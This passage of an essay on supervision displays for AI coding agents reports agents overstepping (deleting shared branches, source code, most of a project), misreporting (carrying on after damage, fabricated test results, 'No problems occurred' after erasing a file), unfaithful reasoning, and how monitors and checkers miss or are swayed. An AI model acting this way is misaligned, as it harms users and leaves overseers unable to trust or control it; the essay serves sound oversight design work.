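A supervisor most needs to see the agent's current goal, because misunderstandings are the most common reason to step in. In the developer survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who intervened because it was about to run a risky command. The display should show how the agent interpreted the request, since repeating the user's words would hide a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

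The user also needs to know what the agent may do without asking. Otherwise, when the agent doesn't ask, they can't tell whether it is doing something risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run. A user with such a rule could wrongly believe that deletions still needed approval, even though a Python program can delete files. A label such as "can delete files in this project without asking" would be clearer than the rule's name.

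A display should give the most prominence to actions that are pending or cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of about a million actions by agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, a display could highlight every irreversible action without constantly distracting the supervisor. But an AI model classified each action in isolation, so it could have missed consequences elsewhere.

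Changes that the user did not command can make the user's correct belief about the system false. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, one cause was that software had shortened a long conversation and dropped an instruction from the text available to the model. The user may still remember an instruction that the agent no longer has. This resembles an unlabeled indirect mode change. The display should show both the change and its cause, because the user can repeat a lost instruction but may need an administrator to reverse a change in company policy.

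The display should show when the agent will stop or hand back control, much as an annunciator shows an armed mode. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic checker reviews risky actions in place of the user. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if there is no user interface. In an unattended "routine," the question waits until someone opens the session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A user who leaves a job running overnight needs to know which of these will happen.

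### An agent cleans up a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the files left over from building a program, build it again, and leave the backups alone. The leftover files are safe to delete because the computer can recreate them.

Wu, Chen and colleagues show that the same command can have different effects in different folders. In their example, an agent proposes running "make clean && make". In one folder, this deletes only leftover files. In another, the project's build instructions make it also delete the source code and the project's history.

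The table imagines what the user would see in the second folder.

| | Bare activity log | Proposed display |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The original request, several screens up | Delete files that the build can recreate, then rebuild |
| Allowed without asking | Nothing shown | Editing files in this folder; permanent deletions need approval |
| Waiting or permanent | "make clean && make" | Will delete leftover files (can be recreated), source code and project history (no other copy) |
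| Changed without a command | "Conversation shortened" | The agent no longer has the instruction about backups, because the software shortened the conversation |
| Will stop | Nothing shown | Now, until the user answers; later, if the build fails |

The log would look the same in the harmless folder, so a user who relied on it could not tell which case applied.

To fill in the third row, the software has to determine what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that saves the state of a sealed workspace before running each command in it. Caper then gives a separate AI model, the approver, a short report of the command's effects. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state.

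Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the same model's own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
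| The same conversation and command, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

With predicted effects, the approver prevented more harm but still blocked most of the harmless commands. It could distinguish harmful from harmless commands only when it saw the observed effects. The approver also did better without the conversation, which suggests that extra information can worsen decisions even for a reader that doesn't get tired. But in these tasks the hidden damage was always unwanted. In real work, a user may want to delete source code, and an approver that hasn't seen the request can't know that.

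Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows the effects of each command to the agent itself by listing the changed files. It holds the changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden damage, including a cleanup script that also deleted the project's README file and backups. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including the cleanup.

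In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, it treated deleting a source folder as a normal part of publishing the program. The changes were in the staging area, where a person could still reject them. In the larger test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, 35% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm with YoloFS, so the agent is a less reliable judge of its own effects than a separate approver.

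Neither study tested whether a busy person would read such a list and act on it. The evidence for the five items is therefore uneven:

| Item | Basis in aviation | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal | The ambiguous descent target at Strasbourg | Indirect: misunderstood tasks are the main reason developers step in |
| Allowed without asking | Active modes on the annunciator | Indirect: many users have very broad permission rules |
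| Waiting or permanent effects | Displays that predict the aircraft's path | Tested, with AI models as readers |
| Changes nobody commanded | Missed indirect mode changes | Reports show that the problem exists, but the remedy is inferred |
| When it will stop | Armed modes | Inferred |

### Seeing and steering

The five items mostly concern what researchers call observability. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers should build in observability and directability from the start. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability lets them easily redirect it when they see a need.

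In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) derived similar requirements from how people work together. Members of a team agree to cooperate, can predict and redirect one another, and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. An automated team member should therefore make its targets, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious. Klein and colleagues also warned that an agent that adapts more may become harder to predict, and that every signal takes up the team's time and effort, which is another argument against showing everything.

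A display can let people see what a system is doing (observability) without letting them redirect it (directability). The Meta director who watched an agent delete her email could not stop it from her phone. So each line of the display should also be a control that lets the user correct the goal, withdraw a permission or hold an action. YoloFS does this for file permissions. While the agent is working, users can change which folders it may use, and the rule applies whatever command the agent tries.

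A supervisor would need to see more than a single gauge of "autonomy". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish how well a machine can do a job from how freely people let it act. People may trust a machine too much if it has more freedom than ability, while too little freedom wastes what it can do. Even when its freedom matches its ability, a highly capable machine causes trouble if the people working with it can't understand it.

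Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turned this research into 14 rules of thumb for designers. One is that a display should show the current mode, its goals, how the system works in that mode, and what would make the mode change. Others are that users should be able to predict the system's actions, take full control, and become more or less involved at the pace the work requires. Another is that designers should avoid unnecessary interruptions.

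The most demanding rule is that a display should reveal when the system's information about the world is wrong, even if the system has not detected the error. This requires evidence from outside the system. On Turkish 1951, that evidence would have been the reading from the working altimeter. In the cleanup example, it is the list of files the command actually deletes.

Jalaeian and colleagues based the rules on a review of 120 articles. They revised an early version after eight practitioners used it to evaluate five designs. Thirteen others then each evaluated two technologies, scored how well each rule applied, and commented on the wording, which led to another revision. This process could show whether designers could understand and use the rules, but it did not test whether products that follow them cause fewer errors. The researchers say the rules still need evaluation in practice.

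### Can the agent write its own status report?

Agents often give inaccurate accounts of their work, so a display they fill in themselves may be unreliable, even though that would be the easiest way to fill it in. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction to the damage was known. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In the developer survey, 41% said they often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken.

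Software can check what an agent did, but it is harder to check why. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer, by putting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

When reasoning models relied on hints in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they mentioned those hints less than 20% of the time. The models are now old and the hints were artificial, so this figure is not a rate for today's agents. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but also that models can keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes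 that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting a key factor. A user therefore can't judge how faithful an explanation is by how sensible it sounds.

Anthropic ran a more direct test while designing auto mode's checker, which in its deployed version sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the checker could also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects the agent's framing influenced the checker, though a longer transcript is also harder to read.

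Reports of uncertainty may be more useful. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It may still ask at the wrong moments, so a user should take its questions seriously but not assume that silence means confidence.

An agent can reasonably write the goal line, because the user knows what they wanted and can spot a mismatch. Software outside the model should fill in the other four lines. Similarly, the FAA does not accept the position of a selector switch as an indication of an autopilot's mode.

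### Other ways to reduce the risk

One alternative is to have fewer modes, as in Boorman and Mumaw's design for airliners. Claude Code instead added auto mode to the four permission modes it had in 2025. Making auto mode the default in August 2026 may have made things simpler for people who never leave it. But whether auto mode allows a particular deletion depends on how a model interprets the conversation, so its behavior can vary widely. Combining modes helps only if people can predict what the combined mode will do, and the argument for combining them in agents still relies on aviation.

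Narrower permissions limit the damage regardless of what the user believes. A sandbox, for example, restricts a command to certain files, but it can't protect those files, such as the source code in the cleanup example. It can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that prevented agents from running tests or building programs, and the software then offered to run the command without protection. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

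Adjustable permissions may reduce this burden. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed user input 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Each task involved a single operation, so longer jobs might require more decisions from the user.

Designers can also require approval at chosen points. Asking too often leads to approval fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them carefully. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding company Cursor, give this as a reason for replacing many prompts with automatic review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

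In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers missed the command even early on. Knowing the risks may not help much either. In the developer survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one.

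People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so they don't show that users would catch a dangerous plan. A plan also can't show what is hidden inside a tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products ask for approval by showing the raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. Products that asked less often and showed the effects when they did ask would address both problems, but the combination needs testing with people.

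The last alternative is a second system that monitors the first. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943, because the testers stopped only six commands that the checker had allowed.

The checker does worse when the danger is less obvious. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In these misses, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it rarely interrupted routine work.

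A checker that reads only text also can't inspect what happens inside a tool. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models on their tasks with hidden damage, and 63% of those tasks still ended in harm. When they replaced its checker with Caper, the figure fell to 7%. On another set of tasks, Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide on a command, and the sealed workspace added about half a second to each allowed command. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed workspace, so the researchers had to cut off the network. A malicious tool could also run harmlessly during the trial run and do its damage later.

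### What if the system is too fast to follow?

An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds leaves its supervisor no time to read even a five-line display, so Bainbridge's argument about checking the decisions of a faster computer also applies.

Anthropic replies that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Its data show that experienced users supervise this way. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the data don't show that they stopped harmful actions in time.

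Designers can delay when an agent's actions become final. With a staging area, the agent can work at full speed, and a person can review the accumulated changes later. Pilots don't have this option, because they can't try out a descent and then undo it.

This does not work for actions such as sending a payment or revealing a password. The software has to forbid these or make the agent wait for an answer. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will stop about eight times, which one person could handle. But someone supervising 50 such agents would face about 400 requests, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands long before they reached that number. At that scale, it would be safer to block the agents from taking most of these actions at all.
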